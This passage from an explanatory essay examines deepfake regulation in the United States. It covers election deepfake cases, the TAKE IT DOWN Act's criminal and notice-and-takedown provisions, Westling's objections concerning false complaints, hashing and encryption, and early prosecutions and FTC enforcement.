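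Public Citizen's evidence was a list of cases. Ron DeSantis's campaign published a fake image of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. A political consultant used a copy of Joe Biden's voice in automated calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Deepfakes also targeted candidates for Congress and for mayor of Chicago. These cases show that American campaigns were using deepfakes, but not that any deepfake changed an election result. They also partly support Westling's complaint about the rule's reach, because a rule for broadcast, cable and satellite would not have covered the Biden calls or Musk's post.

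Both sets of evidence end before the November vote. They also predate Veo 3 and Sora 2, video generators whose clips people later struggled to recognize as AI-generated, so they are a poor guide to the 2026 midterms.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress did legislate on another kind of deepfake with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, published without that person's consent. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

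The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that, for a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either intended or caused harm. The offense does not cover images that the person had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, or matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish is a separate crime.

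The other half is a notice-and-takedown procedure. The person affected must send the platform a signed, written complaint that identifies the image, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. These duties began on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

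### Harm without deception

Westling's 2019 argument was about whether viewers believe a fake. It barely addresses the harm to people shown in sexual deepfakes, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the images are fake.

James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed several women, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that one woman and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Strahler's messages included AI-generated images of the woman in sexual acts with men, some of them male relatives. The images threatened and humiliated her even though she knew the scenes had never happened, so labeling them as AI would not have prevented the harm.

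Courts had accepted a version of this point before generative AI existed. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bond, 2025), a memo urging House members to pass the bill, cites two federal appeals court rulings on "morphed" images that put real children's faces on other people's bodies. In the first, from 2005, the court held that the child is "victimized every time the picture is displayed," although that child took no part in making it. Both cases concerned minors, whom the law protects more strongly, so they don't settle the question for adults.

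The Act defines a digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one, but prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed the image was real.

In his analysis of the bill, Westling accepted that such images harm people, and he did not apply his 2019 argument to them or propose waiting for society to adapt. Punishing the person who publishes them is also consistent with his 2019 brief with Duan, in which they wanted the law to target people who make and share harmful fakes. He objected mostly to what the bill would do to platforms.

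### Westling's objections to the bill

The American Action Forum published *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, its analysis of the bill, in March 2025, between the Senate and House votes. The analysis raised four problems and suggested a change for each.

Westling's first concern was that the bill's criminal half might apply to platforms as well as users. Section 230 would not protect platforms, since it doesn't apply to federal crimes. The bill required knowledge, but he wrote that the law generally treats a platform that moderates content as knowing about everything on its service. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 article on the EARN IT Act, where he wrote that a platform was criminally liable only for material it actually knew about. The Congressional Research Service is closer to his earlier view, saying that "knowingly" typically requires actual awareness, although courts have sometimes considered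 evidence that a defendant deliberately avoided finding out.

Congress did not add the sentence Westling wanted, which would have said that the criminal provisions do not apply to platforms. The Act has a defense for services that only provide a connection, but companies that own or control the system involved in the violation cannot use it. Platforms therefore still risk criminal liability, most plausibly when they know what an image is and keep it up.

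His second concern was false complaints. A photographer might post a nude portrait with the model's consent, and a stranger who dislikes it might file a complaint in the model's name. The complaint would look valid because it has a link, a signature and a statement of good faith. The platform would then have 48 hours to act. Removing the portrait is safer, because the platform may face a penalty if it ignores a real complaint, but the Act shields it from liability for acting in good faith on an apparent violation, even if the complaint is false. The platform should then look for identical copies, so the portrait may disappear from other accounts too. The Act gives the photographer no way to challenge the complaint or the removals.

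An article from the National Association of Attorneys General contrasts this with copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice and punishes frivolous claims. Even with those protections, according to the article, platforms tend to remove material without checking each claim. The article's claim that platforms "simply must remove" whatever someone reports goes too far, because the duty depends on a valid request. Under FTC guidance, platforms should also give the complainant an explanation when they have not removed something. But platforms still have a strong incentive to remove material.

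Westling suggested a right of appeal, which Congress did not include. An appeal would have helped the photographer get the portrait restored, but only after it had been taken down, and it would not have deterred the stranger. A penalty for knowingly false complaints would have been a better deterrent.

In the memo, Bond also answered a related criticism, that the takedown rules could apply to lawful pornography. Bond said the Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law with exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. But Bond's citations place the definition and the exceptions in different subsections of that law, so borrowing the definition may not bring in the exceptions. Even a narrow definition would not stop someone from lying about who they are. Bond made a stronger case for a deadline, citing a mother who told senators that Snapchat took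 nearly nine months to remove AI-generated nude images of her daughter, despite repeated requests.

The third problem was the phrase "reasonable efforts." Platforms usually find copies by hashing, which turns a file into a short code they can compare with other files' codes. People can alter an image to avoid a match, and Westling feared that platforms would be liable for the copies they missed. He proposed a safe harbor, a guarantee that a platform using certain hashing technologies had done enough. The final law has no such guarantee, but it limits the duty to "known identical copies." This should protect a platform that misses an altered version, though the victim may have to complain again. The FTC recommends hashing in its compliance guidance but doesn't promise that hashing will be enough.

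Westling's last objection concerned end-to-end encryption. An encrypted messaging service can't search for copies of an image without weakening its encryption, so he suggested exempting such services from the duty to identify and remove images. The Act exempts email and broadband providers but not encrypted messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the covered services. Courts could still narrow the conflict, because the takedown duty applies to images someone has "published." The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might decide that a message to one person is not publication, although at least one court has interpreted publishing more broadly in another context.

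On 8 May 2026, eleven days before the platform duties began, Meta ended end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* notes the timing, which fits Westling's argument. But Meta said it made the change because very few people used the feature, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Instagram removes end-to-end encryption*. Open Terms Archive also describes internal documents in which Meta executives had doubted that the company could keep users safe on encrypted services. The Act may have contributed to Meta's decision, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that it did.

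### Enforcement so far

Strahler pleaded guilty under the Act's criminal provisions in April 2026, and a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in September. The case also involved cyberstalking and obscene images of child sexual abuse. Since the Act's maximum terms are two and three years, most of the sentence presumably comes from those other crimes. NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that federal authorities also seized two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes. These cases show that prosecutors will use the Act against people and sites devoted to such images, but they don't test whether an ordinary platform could face charges for what its users post.

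The FTC started with warnings, writing to large companies including Meta, Apple, X and Reddit to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May 2026 it also sent letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which use AI to remove clothes from pictures of people. Westling had approved of leaving enforcement to the FTC because he thought letting individuals sue platforms would encourage even more removals. But he warned that the agency might use the law as a pretext to punish companies for unrelated moderation decisions, and he urged Congress to watch for this.

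The FTC (2026) also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests, and it was still inviting reports on 23 September (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The site is not for people whose lawful posts were removed, so the over-removal Westling predicted will be harder to count than the failures to remove images that the law was meant to fix.
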